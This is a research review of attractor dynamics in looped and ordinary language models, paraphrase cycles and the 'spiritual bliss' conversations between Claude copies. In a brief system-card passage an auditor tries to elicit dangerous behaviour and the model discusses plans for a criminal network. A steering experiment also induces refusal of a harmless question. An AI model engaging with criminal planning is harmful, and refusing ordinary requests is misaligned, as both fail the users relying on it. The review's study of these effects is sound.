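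Ren and Liu found a pattern in the wrong answers by counting how often a digit repeats within a row, column or box. This count is zero for a valid grid. It had a shallow local minimum near the misleading point, and rose slightly on the way to the solution before falling to zero. The point resembles a spurious memory in a Hopfield network, although Ren and Liu caution that HRM may not be minimising the count at all.

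### Does HRM guess?

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM's behavior resembles guessing more than reasoning, because it tends to stick to the first fixed point it meets. If so, more attempts should help. They varied the attempts in two ways, without disturbing the latent state directly. They swapped the puzzle's digits, for example writing every 1 as a 7 and every 7 as a 1, which gives an equivalent puzzle that HRM treats as new. They also used ten versions of the model saved at different times in training. They then took the most common answer among the completed attempts as the final answer.

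| Attempts | Accuracy, original training (%) | Accuracy, with easier puzzles added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 55.0 | 59.9 |
| Ten saved versions | 64.2 | 79.3 |
| Relabelled digits | 73.2 | 78.4 |
| Both | 85.4 | 96.9 |

The 96.9 per cent figure therefore measures the accuracy of voting across many runs, not how often a single run settles on the right answer. Voting works well here because correct runs all give the same answer, while wrong runs can give many different ones.

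The gain from relabelling shows that HRM's success depends on details that are irrelevant to the solution. This is evidence against HRM using a complete and systematic method, but a systematic search can also depend on such details. For example, a program that tries digits in order, with a time limit, would solve some puzzles only after relabelling.

The sudden drops in error are also weaker evidence of guessing than they seem. Ren and Liu found that the error on a single puzzle often stays flat and then drops to zero, although the average over all puzzles falls smoothly. The latent state may still be progressing while the output error is flat. Near a saddle, for instance, a small displacement can grow steadily for many passes before it changes a single digit. "Guessing" describes well how the result depends on the starting conditions, but it doesn't explain what the model computes in the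 passes before the drop.

### A cycle that may compute parity

A looped model can also answer correctly without settling. In *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026) studied a small looped transformer that determines whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. For a string of n bits, it answers after n loops. The model trained on strings of up to 21 bits and was correct on every test string of 40 bits.

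On the alternating string 0101…, the latent vector at the answer position repeated approximately every four loops. States four loops apart had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Kaissis and colleagues sorted the states into four groups and found that the model moved through them in a nearly fixed order. They then replaced the model's output layer with a table that assigns "odd" or "even" to each group. The table was correct on all new alternating strings and on about 93 per cent of the ordinary 40-bit test strings, where guessing would get 50 per cent.

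The period of four may arise because the model processes one bit per loop and tracks whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. For 0101…, that gives even, odd, odd, even, and then the sequence repeats. If this explanation is right, a string of ones should give a cycle of two, and 001 repeated should give a cycle of six. If the period stayed at four for these strings, the cycle would come from the network itself rather than the input.

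The model's answer depends on when it stops, because the same cycle passes through states for both "odd" and "even". The similarity of 0.95 shows that the state returns near its earlier position, but testing whether the cycle is an attractor would require perturbing the state slightly and checking whether it returns to the cycle.

### Models trained to reach attractors

Fixed points that arise as a by-product can be wrong or unstable, so some researchers build them into the design. In Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer produces a first estimate of the output and a smaller network refines it. A solver runs the smaller network repeatedly until a step changes the state by less than a set fraction of the state's length. Every intermediate state can be decoded into predicted tokens, unlike the hidden state of a classical deep equilibrium model.

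At 770 million parameters, the Attractor Model reached a perplexity of 12.09 on held-out text, compared with 12.49 for Parcae and 13.08 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also report that it outperforms a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on twice as much text. It scored higher on their main set of benchmarks (26.8 against 25.5) and on a word-prediction test, but the larger model had a lower perplexity, at 11.95.

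After training, the refinement was almost unnecessary. The first guess was already close to the fixed point, and decoding that guess directly gave nearly the same quality. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this "equilibrium internalization". The search for a fixed point evidently helped to train the first network, but most of the trained model's computation happens before the loop begins, so an analysis of the attractor alone would miss it.

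A version of the Attractor Model, which solves for a fixed point, was also tested on puzzles, again with about 1,000 training examples. It did better than the Tiny Recursive Model, a looped model related to HRM, at 27 million parameters but worse at 7 million. At the larger size, it solved 91.4 per cent of Sudoku-Extreme and 93.1 per cent of a set of difficult mazes, while the Tiny Recursive Model solved none. At the smaller size, it solved 54.3 per cent of the Sudoku puzzles and 46.7 per cent of the mazes, compared with 74.7 and 85.3 per cent for the Tiny Recursive Model.

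In *Flow Reasoning Models*, Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues (2026) explicitly trained a model to have correct fixed points. The model starts with random noise and moves it towards a completed grid. At each stage it also receives its previous prediction, and with the noise held fixed, each repetition of this feedback is a step of the form z → f(z). In ordinary training, the model receives predictions from only a single pass, but in use it has to correct predictions that have gone through many passes. The new method, Fixed-Point Forcing, trains the model on predictions from its own longer runs.

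| Training | Sudoku-Extreme (%) | Zebra logic puzzles (%) | Mazes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 13.1 | 62.3 | 77.6 |
| Feedback | 32.6 | 36.9 | 96.2 |
| Feedback and Fixed-Point Forcing | 99.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |

These figures are averages over three training runs. On the Zebra puzzles, the runs without Fixed-Point Forcing varied so much that the apparent harm from feedback may be due to chance. Fixed-Point Forcing also added a second stage of training, which on Sudoku-Extreme was as long as the first, so some of the gain may come from longer training. Longer training alone seems unlikely to raise accuracy from 33 to 99 per cent.

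### What a settled state reveals about the answer

*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) interprets a fixed point as the completion of the reasoning process. Further passes change nothing at a fixed point, but the answer may still be wrong. With ordinary feedback training, the predictions of Helbling and colleagues' model moved further from the correct Sudoku solution while the changes between passes shrank, so the model was settling on its errors and becoming more confident in them.

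Helbling and colleagues also measured how well the size of the last change distinguishes solved puzzles from unsolved ones. The AUROC was 0.50 after ordinary feedback training, no better than chance, and 1.00 after Fixed-Point Forcing. Convergence can therefore be an excellent sign of correctness, but only with suitable training. They say that it is not a formal certificate.

A useful way to test whether convergence is informative is to compare how often a model settles when it is right with how often it settles when it is wrong. A high success rate among settled runs is not enough, because the model may be right on most problems anyway. If a model solves 90 of 100 problems and settles on all 90, but also settles on five of the ten it gets wrong, then 90 of its 95 settled answers are correct. That is about 95 per cent, compared with 90 per cent of all its answers.

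That comparison has to use problems like the ones people will rely on the model to solve. HRM kept its correct solutions on difficult puzzles but lost them on easy ones, so results from one level of difficulty did not hold at another. Anyone can check a finished Sudoku grid against the rules. Convergence would be more useful as a sign of correctness for open-ended questions, which have no such check, but the puzzle results don't show that it works there.

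Even when a model settles on the right answer, the settled state may not show how it got there. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) describes 64 looped transformers that were all perfect on problems of the lengths used in training, but whose accuracy on longer problems ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Once a loop has reached its fixed point, the Jacobian and the activations are the same on every further pass, whatever happened earlier. Researchers therefore have to examine the passes before a model settles to tell whether it has a general method.

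## Whether ordinary language models have attractors between their layers

The layers of an ordinary transformer have different weights, so no step repeats, and there is no answer to where a vector would end up after endless repetition unless one adds an assumption. Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, assume that the layers together act like one simple map applied several times. Research on activation plateaus gives up repetition and measures whether a disturbance at an early layer still matters at a late one. Jaca and colleagues study the generation of text, where the model does repeat a step. (Fumero and colleagues instead created a repeated step by feeding the final vectors back into the first layer.)

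Comparing distances at different layers also requires a choice of scale, because vectors in the residual stream usually get longer from layer to layer, and each attention or feedforward block rescales its input to a roughly standard length. If a vector grows from length 10 to length 40 while a small sideways displacement grows from 1 to 2, the displacement doubles, but the angle between the original and displaced vectors halves, from about 5.7 to 2.9 degrees. The next block responds mainly to the angle, so the angle is the better measure of whether a disturbance is growing or shrinking.

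### Clusters of prompts as concept attractors

Chytas and Singh begin by observing that prompts on the same subject have similar vectors at certain layers. They wrote seven prompts for each of four fictional worlds (Harry Potter, Narnia, Star Wars and The Lord of the Rings). In Llama 3.1 8B, the prompts for each world clustered separately at layer 24, although they shared almost no keywords. Works of literature clustered at layer 18, programming languages at layer 19 and natural languages at layer 27.

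To explain the clusters, Chytas and Singh use iterated function systems, a theory from the study of fractals. Such a system consists of one or more contractions, and applying them over and over to any set of points leads to the same limiting set, its attractor. For each concept they fit a single map

φ(v) = Mv + t,

where M is a matrix with a spectral norm below 1 and t is a constant vector. They choose M, t and a number of repetitions so that repeatedly applying φ to each prompt's vector from before the first layer comes as close as possible to that prompt's vector at the chosen layer. Since φ is a contraction, it has exactly one fixed point, and they expect the cluster to lie near it.

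A good fit is weak evidence, because a trivial map can achieve it. If M is zero and t is the average of the cluster, one application of φ sends every prompt to that average, and the remaining error is the spread of the cluster. A contraction therefore fits any tight cluster well, whatever the layers did to produce it.

The fit also leaves out how the model assigns a prompt to a cluster. Each concept has its own fitted map φ, but the model applies the same weights to every prompt. The map fitted to Harry Potter would also send a question about Star Wars to the Harry Potter cluster, so someone has to know the prompt's subject before choosing a map. A more demanding test would be to fit one nonlinear map with several attractors and check whether it sends each new prompt to the right one.

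Clusters can form without any contraction. Suppose two prompts have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the layers add (10, 10) to both. The results, (11, 10) and (10, 11), are as far apart as before, but their cosine similarity has risen from 0 to 0.995. Chytas and Singh use cosine similarity to choose the layer at which a concept is most distinct, so their clusters could arise this way. For example, when prompts contain words like "Gandalf" and "Mount Doom", the layers might add similar information about their shared subject to each prompt's vector.

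### Averages that work as tools

In their experiments, Chytas and Singh use the average of a concept's vectors as its attractor. But any set of vectors has an average, so calculating one does not show that nearby states converge to it. In the one-unit network tanh(2z), for example, the average of the two attractors is 0, the unstable fixed point between them. Chytas and Singh also find that English sentences from two datasets with different styles form two clusters, and their overall average would lie between the clusters.

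The averages contain information about their subjects. When Chytas and Singh applied the model's output layer to them, the top tokens for Harry Potter included "wizard", "Hogwarts", "London" and the pound sign. Those for the Lord of the Rings included "Tolkien" and "Auckland", a city in New Zealand, where the films were made. Some of these tokens did not occur in the prompts. The match is sometimes loose, since "Tolkien" also appears in the list for Narnia, which C. S. Lewis wrote.

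Chytas and Singh then used the averages to make a model withhold information about particular authors. The TOFU benchmark contains 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each, and a model trained on all of them has to "forget" 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors. Their method compares the model's vector at layer 24 with the stored average for each author to be forgotten. If the cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, the method replaces the answer with a fixed refusal. This filters the model's answers without removing its knowledge.

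In the table, overlap measures how much of the correct answer the model still gives to questions about the authors it should forget, so lower is better. Utility measures its performance on everything else, so higher is better. ECO, a competing method, detects forbidden questions with a trained classifier and corrupts the vectors of those prompts.

| Method | Utility, 1% | Overlap, 1% | Utility, 5% | Overlap, 5% | Utility, 10% | Overlap, 10% |
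|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.67 | 97.67 | 62.67 | 97.67 | 62.67 | 97.67 |
| ECO | 62.57 | 3.32 | 62.57 | 7.62 | 62.35 | 6.94 |
| Averages | 62.67 | 0.48 | 61.20 | 10.33 | 61.34 | 19.54 |

The averages do better when the model must forget two authors. When it must forget ten or twenty, ECO makes it forget more and preserves slightly more of its utility. The averages are more convenient, because they require no training and no examples of what the model should keep.

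Another experiment subtracted the average vector of toxic sentences at layer 16 while the model rewrote such sentences. The toxicity score fell from 71.6 to 37.7, and to 39.5 with an existing method that uses pairs of toxic and harmless sentences. But subtracting the average kept less of the original wording, with an overlap of 61.3 compared with 66.0, so it isn't clearly the better method. In a third experiment, adding the average vector for a programming language made the model translate code into that language without being told to.

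These results show that the averages separate subjects and influence the output. Many useful directions in a latent space do both without being attractors. A strong attractor should make a model harder to steer, since later layers would undo small pushes. The pushes here may have been large enough to reach another basin, or there may have been no basin. Varying the size of the push would help distinguish these cases, because with a basin the output should hardly change for small pushes and then switch abruptly as they grow.

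### Activation plateaus

In an interim report, *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) disturbed the last token's vector at an early layer of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and measured the resulting change in the last layer or in the predicted probabilities. The change was small near a real activation and rose steeply further away. The flat region around the activation is called an activation plateau.

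They were testing a theory about superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so the features interfere. If feature A is active with strength 1 and its direction overlaps with that of feature B by 0.1, a unit that detects B receives 0.1 even though B is absent. If the unit outputs zero for any input below 0.2, it removes this error. As a side effect, small disturbances along B don't change the unit's output, which creates a plateau.

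Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for plateaus in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the last-token vectors A and B of two prompts after the first layer and replaced A with A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. For each value they measured how far the vector after the last layer had moved, as a share of its movement at α = 1. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, the typical curve of this share against α was flat at both ends and rose steeply in between.

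The curves were nearly straight in untrained models and became steeper with training and in larger models, so the plateaus come from training and not from the architecture alone. Janiak and colleagues found similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

A flat response could support three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- The output is insensitive to the disturbance.
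- The layers shrink the disturbance.
- The insensitive region corresponds to a concept.

The first claim doesn't imply the others. Suppose a state has two coordinates, x and y, and the output depends only on x. A push along y never affects the output, even if no layer shrinks the push and the region where it has no effect means nothing to a person. The curves of Janiak and colleagues show insensitivity, at least for the models and prompts they tested.

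The choice of control also matters. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) reexamined a finding that the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders disturb a model unusually strongly. When they compared the errors with a better set of control directions, the effect was no longer abnormally large.

### Directions that end a plateau early

If plateaus result from error correction, a model should respond more strongly to a push along one feature than to an equally long push spread over several. In the example with a threshold of 0.2, a push along B has an effect once it is longer than 0.2. A push split evenly between B and another feature at right angles has only about 0.71 of its length along each, so it must be longer than 0.28 to have an effect.

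Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this on six models from different families with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They disturbed the last token's vector a at layer 2 by rotating it through an angle α:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d,

where d is a direction of length 1 at right angles to a. The rotation keeps the length of a unchanged, so a larger effect can't come from a longer vector. They measured the response at the second-to-last layer and took the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau ends at the angle where this response exceeds a threshold, which they set separately for each pair of directions.

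For a pair of directions and their mixtures, they fitted the equation

(x/x₁)ᵖ + (y/y₁)ᵖ = 1.

Here x and y are the components of a push that just ends the plateau, and x₁ and y₁ are the lengths needed to end it along each direction alone. If p is 2, the boundary is an ellipse, and a mixture is neither more nor less effective after accounting for each direction's sensitivity. If p is above 2, an even mixture needs a larger push, by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p) when both directions are equally sensitive. The last column gives this increase for the mean p.

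| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

A contrastive direction is the average difference in activations between prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO is an algorithm that searches for directions with large effects on later layers. Contrastive, MELBO and sparse autoencoder directions are candidates for features, and the other three types are controls. Random differences are the strictest control because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built them from real activations, like the contrastive directions, but paired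 the prompts at random.

The contrastive result is the most convincing because it held in all six models and with other layers, thresholds and measures of the response. Also, p fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the concepts. The MELBO result is less convincing because its interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps the interval for the random differences.

The effect is also small, well below the 41 per cent that a strict threshold for each feature would give. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that this is because their candidate directions only approximate the model's real features. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the exact directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. This makes their explanation plausible, but that network had two layers and an unusual activation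 function.

A high p is not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions that maximise p found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. The results show that a model responds differently to some meaningful directions, but not that it has a basin for each concept. The favoured directions are those along which the smallest push is needed to leave a plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may come from some other kind of learned robustness.

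### Whether the layers shrink a disturbance

A plateau alone doesn't show that the layers shrink displacements. Suppose two vectors are 1 apart after the first layer and 10 apart after the last. If moving a fifth of the way from one to the other after the first layer produces only 5 per cent of the final distance, the curve has a clear plateau, even though a displacement of 0.2 has grown to 0.5.

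Attention could also make the output insensitive to disturbances. When researchers disturb only the last token's vector, later layers can retrieve the lost information from earlier tokens, even if the disturbed vector never returns to the path it would have followed.

Other evidence suggests that attention isn't the whole explanation. Shinkle and Heimersheim's *Activation plateaus* (2025) traced the effect mainly to the feedforward layers. In several experiments, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues' *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) therefore removed the context, leaving only the beginning-of-text marker. The paper examined three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3) and a Llama 3 model trained to follow instructions.

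They chose a circle of vectors centred on the origin and passing through a real activation, so all the vectors have the same length. They sent the circle through one or more layers and measured how fast the output changes with the angle around the circle. Where the speed is low, neighbouring vectors end up closer together than they do elsewhere on the circle. Real activations lay in regions of low speed, with peaks in speed roughly 90 degrees away on either side.

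Finlayson and colleagues made some artificial activations by shuffling coordinates between real ones, and others by drawing random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. These artificial activations also lay in regions of low speed, so low speed alone does not distinguish real activations. They then measured speed along circles that passed through two activations. Speed usually peaked between two real activations, while two artificial ones usually shared a single region of low speed. The height of the peak distinguished real from artificial pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996.

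An earlier test on GPT-2 also found a difference between real and artificial activations, though not quite the same one. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from the features of a sparse autoencoder and found that these lacked the plateaus of real ones. The two studies used different models, artificial vectors and measurements, so their results may not contradict each other.

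Finlayson and colleagues call the low-speed regions "attracting basins", but they define low speed relative to the rest of the circle. If the layers stretch distances by a factor of 1.5 near an activation and by 3 at the barrier, the region around the activation counts as a basin even though the vectors in it move apart. The angle between those vectors may still shrink if their lengths grow by more than a factor of 1.5. Reporting the speed relative to this growth would show whether the angle shrinks.

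A barrier on one circle also doesn't prove that two activations lie in separate basins. A path around the barrier may connect them, and a space with thousands of dimensions has many possible paths. Finlayson and colleagues also mapped some two-dimensional surfaces through three activations, which show more paths but still only a tiny part of the space.

Their other evidence for error correction comes from changes in length. Most layers lengthen real activations moderately, but many layers shorten the artificial ones. Shortening is unlikely to happen by chance, because a random update in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to the vector and so lengthens it slightly. To shorten the vector, an update has to point partly against it. In the layer where the difference was clearest, the change in length distinguished real activations from random vectors of the same mean and covariance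 with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997, depending on the model. In other layers the result was sometimes close to chance.

As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth rates approached those of real ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the model moving the artificial activations into more natural regions. But two activations can grow at the same rate in very different regions. The interpretation would be stronger if the angle between an artificial activation and a real one it started near also shrank.

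Jaca and colleagues measured the size of a disturbance after every layer. In a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, tiny disturbances to a token's vector grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle and shrank in the last few. They found the same pattern in a 3.8-billion-parameter model. This is the most direct evidence that layers shrink disturbances, but only for the last few layers. Finlayson and colleagues found their barriers in the middle layers, where Jaca and colleagues saw little change in the size of disturbances.

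Jaca and colleagues also found that feedforward blocks stretch disturbances, which seems to conflict with the idea that these blocks correct errors. Part of the conflict disappears when we consider the whole layer, because a block's output is added to the existing vector. The Jacobian of the sum is therefore the identity plus the Jacobian of the block. If the block turns a disturbance of 1 into −1.2, adding the original disturbance leaves only −0.2. A block that stretches disturbances can thus make the layer shrink them, and a block that shrinks them can make the layer stretch them. The norm of the block's Jacobian alone doesn't show whether the layer shrinks or stretches disturbances.

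### Whether a basin corresponds to a concept

Janiak and colleagues suggest that plateaus correspond to differences in meaning. They compared three pairs of prompts they considered similar with three they considered dissimilar. The prompts in each pair differed only in the last word. The output changed almost in proportion to α for the similar pairs, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", but jumped for the dissimilar pairs.

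The jumps may depend on the predicted next word rather than on meaning. In one of the dissimilar pairs, "And then she picked up the phone to call her" is matched with the same sentence ending in "him". The two are close in meaning, but the model continues the first with "mom" and the second with a full stop. The straight lines for the similar pairs are also ambiguous, because each curve shows the change as a share of that pair's own total. A straight line shows that the path crosses no sharp boundary, but only the size of the total change could show that both prompts lie on the same plateau.

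Finlayson and colleagues looked for basins along directions whose meaning they already knew. In the instruction-following Llama 3 model, the direction from compliance to refusal often had two regions of low expansion, one containing activations from ordinary answers and the other activations from refusals. When the user asked why the sky is blue, moving just the first activation of the response into the refusal region made the model refuse. A single push can therefore have lasting effects, but the model also reads the changed first word as input for the rest of its answer, so the latent state alone need not sustain the refusal. They give a few illustrated examples but no success rate.

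The evidence for languages is more systematic. Finlayson and colleagues averaged layer-16 activations from English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles, then studied the plane spanned by the differences between these averages. Activations from each language lay in a separate region of low expansion, and the English region was the largest. Along the line from English to Chinese, the language of the model's next token mostly changed where the activation crossed from one region to the other.

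They then tested whether the regions help with steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Adding the difference between the Chinese and English averages makes the model more likely to continue an English text in Chinese. The usual method adds the same vector every time. Their adaptive method adjusts the vector's strength for each activation, so that the activation moves to the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring region. The table shows the percentage of most probable next tokens that fall in each category, for 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from general web text. Tokens that could belong to either category, such as punctuation, count towards neither.

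| Steering strength | Wikipedia, Chinese | Wikipedia, not Chinese | Web, Chinese | Web, not Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, not tuned | 59.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| Fixed, tuned | 68.1 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Adaptive | 69.1 | 10.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |

The adaptive method was better in every comparison, and Finlayson and colleagues found all the differences statistically significant. On web text it reduced non-Chinese tokens by 19 per cent, or only 1.6 percentage points, and on Wikipedia it gained about one point or less. The low-speed points are therefore useful targets, though most of the improvement over untuned steering came from tuning a fixed strength. A useful control would move each activation to the average Chinese position along the same direction. That rule also adapts to each activation but doesn't use the basins.

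The last of the three claims still has the narrowest support. The researchers chose the concepts and directions beforehand, and a language is an unusually favourable case because it determines which tokens can come next. Random pairs of real activations also tended to have a barrier between them, so most basins probably do not match anything as broad as a language. Researchers do not yet know what distinguishes these smaller basins from one another.

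### Divergence during generation

Stability from layer to layer does not guarantee stability from token to token. Jaca and colleagues had their 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model choose the most probable token at every step, so the same starting vectors should always produce the same text. They added random disturbances of length about 0.0004 to the prompt's vectors and compared the resulting texts and latent states.

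In about 90 per cent of pairs, the two runs first produced identical tokens, and the distance between their latent states stayed small or even shrank. Then one token differed and the distance jumped. Jaca and colleagues interpret these jumps as a sign of chaos and describe the distance with the formula

d(t) ≈ d(0)e^(λt),

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby states separate. A chaotic system has a positive λ.

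Because of the jumps, the data don't fit this formula well. Jaca and colleagues found no reliable value for λ, so they used the number of tokens before the first difference instead. A jump can also occur without chaos. If the two most probable tokens have scores of 2.00 and 1.99, a change of 0.02 in one score can reverse their order. From then on the model continues two different texts, whose latent states need not stay close.

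Choosing a token can also remove a disturbance. As long as both runs choose the same token, the model receives the same new input, and the disturbance remains only in the vectors stored for earlier tokens. An experiment that let the model attend only to a limited number of recent tokens confirms this. With some medium-sized windows, the runs stayed identical because the disturbed prompt dropped out of the window before any token changed. With large windows, the prompt remained visible and the runs eventually diverged.

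Rounding may also contribute to the divergence. These runs used a numerical format that rounds activations between 0.5 and 1 in steps of about 0.0005, which is similar to the length of the disturbances. This makes it difficult to compare them with smaller disturbances, as one would normally do to help establish chaos.

Jaca and colleagues also drew recurrence plots, which mark every pair of times at which a run's latent states are close to each other. A diagonal line means that two stretches of the run follow similar paths. Plots of the states after the first layer looked mostly random. Plots of the states after the last layer contained many short diagonals, as in the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. They also contained blocks where the text stayed on one subject and regular stripes where the model was writing a list.

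The dependence on subjects and lists suggests that some of the structure comes from language rather than from the model's dynamics. One could test this by recording the same model's states while it reads human-written text. If the diagonals also appeared there, they would not be evidence of chaos in generation. Jaca and colleagues set the closeness threshold so that 3 or 5 per cent of all pairs counted as close, so only the arrangement of the marks is informative, not their number.

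Texts can diverge after a small disturbance even if activations have plateaus. On a plateau, a small disturbance hardly changes the result of a single pass through the layers, which should make the next token less likely to change. But over hundreds of tokens, even a robust model may reach a point where two words are almost equally likely, and one changed word is a much larger disturbance than the original one. Researchers could connect the two lines of research by measuring whether texts take longer to diverge when the activations are further from the edge of a plateau.

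## Repeated rewriting and conversations that settle into a pattern

A language model that repeatedly rewrites its own output in response to the same request, such as "Please paraphrase the following text", tends to alternate between two wordings. When two copies of a model reply to each other, some pairs end up exchanging blessings and descriptions of silence. Researchers have called both patterns attractors.

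The state here is a text, not a latent vector like those that Jaca and colleagues followed during generation. The smallest edit to a text adds, removes or replaces one token, so there is no Jacobian to show whether arbitrarily small changes grow or shrink. Because most models sample tokens at random, a pattern can be stable only in the sense that later texts will probably stay close to it.

In a conversation, the state also grows. Each model takes the whole transcript as input, so the state gets longer with every message and never repeats. A growing conversation therefore has no fixed points or cycles in the strict sense. A summary of the state, such as the wording or tone of the latest message, can still settle, but it doesn't determine what comes next. If the latest message in two conversations is "Thank you", one may be about to end while the other returns to an unfinished proof. Any claim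 about a conversational attractor therefore depends on which summary the researchers chose.

### Paraphrases that alternate between two wordings

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase texts 15 times, each time starting from the previous paraphrase. The models included GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The texts were 1,000 English sentences, 300 English paragraphs and 400 Chinese sentences. In each round the model produced ten candidates, and the most probable one became the next input, which limited the role of chance.

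In one example, a paragraph praising Australia, the versions from odd rounds contain "fair compensation" and "stunning landscapes", while those from even rounds contain "fair pay" and "breathtaking landscapes". This alternation runs from the first round through the seventh while other phrases are still changing, so the rewrites form an approximate cycle of two texts.

Wang and colleagues measured the pattern using edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, scaled from 0 to 1. Their score is 1 minus the average edit distance between each paraphrase and the one two rounds earlier. For English sentences, the score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B.

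A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so we have to compare neighbouring rounds as well to identify a cycle of two. Wang and colleagues plotted the distances between all pairs of rounds and found that even rounds resemble other even rounds more than they resemble odd ones.

The cycle probably has two texts because a request for a paraphrase rules out repeating the input. If A is a paraphrase of B, then B is also a paraphrase of A, so the shortest pattern that satisfies the request alternates between them. Another experiment supports this explanation. When the model was also given the text that came before its input and had to produce something different from both, the cycle lengthened to three texts. The request seems to set the length of the cycle, while the model's bias toward a few wordings explains why it returns to them.

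The models' probabilities show this preference developing. As the rounds went on, consecutive paraphrases became easier to predict from each other, and the ten candidates in each round became more alike.

Polishing, simplifying, translating and changing the style of a text gave scores between 0.65 and 0.87. For translation and style, however, the procedure itself alternates between two requests, such as translating into Chinese and then back into English. If the English is similar every second round, this shows that the round trip has something close to a fixed point, but not that the model would cycle without the alternating requests.

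The alternation between two wordings was hard to remove. It persisted when Wang and colleagues chose one of four similar prompts at random in each round, and when they rotated among four models. It also persisted when they raised the temperature, a setting that gives less probable words a better chance, from 0.6 to 1.5. Higher temperatures produced nonsense. Other changes weakened the pattern by different amounts:

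| Change | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that demands varied words and sentence structures | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting words at random | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The last three changes affected 5 per cent of the text in every round. Choosing less probable candidates also weakened the cycle, so part of its regularity comes from always keeping the most probable one. Always choosing the least probable candidate weakened the cycle most but preserved less of the original meaning.

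### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

Anthropic's May 2025 system card, which reports on the testing of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, describes the best-known conversational attractor. It appeared in conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 that were given only minimal prompts, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or nearly empty messages.

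The range of 90 to 100 per cent refers to the talk of consciousness. For the spiritual ending, the system card says only "most", although later papers sometimes apply that range to the whole progression. Anthropic named the ending the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to produce it. The name describes the text, and Anthropic says it is uncertain whether such behaviour reveals anything about the model's welfare.

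Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5 per cent of them. A spiral emoji appeared 15 times per conversation on average, but only 16.5 per cent of conversations used it. One conversation contained 2,725 of them, about 91 per cent of the total. The share of conversations containing a word or emoji is therefore better evidence of a common ending than the average count.

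Two other results show that the ending depends on the set-up. When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, usually with thanks but without the spiritual phase. In automated tests that gave the model a task or role, some of them harmful, about 13 per cent of conversations reached the spiritual phase within 50 turns. In one of these conversations, an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, and Claude moved from plans for a criminal network to Buddhist terms.

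One proposed mechanism is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth. If every message were 10 per cent warmer than the last, warmth would grow about 17-fold in 30 messages. An attractor also requires a limit to this growth. In the one-unit network, for example, the step tanh(2z) pushes states away from 0 and then flattens out near 1. In a conversation, the limit might be the point at which the messages contain little except thanks and silence. The mechanism is plausible, but the system card doesn't test it.

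### Debates that end differently for each model

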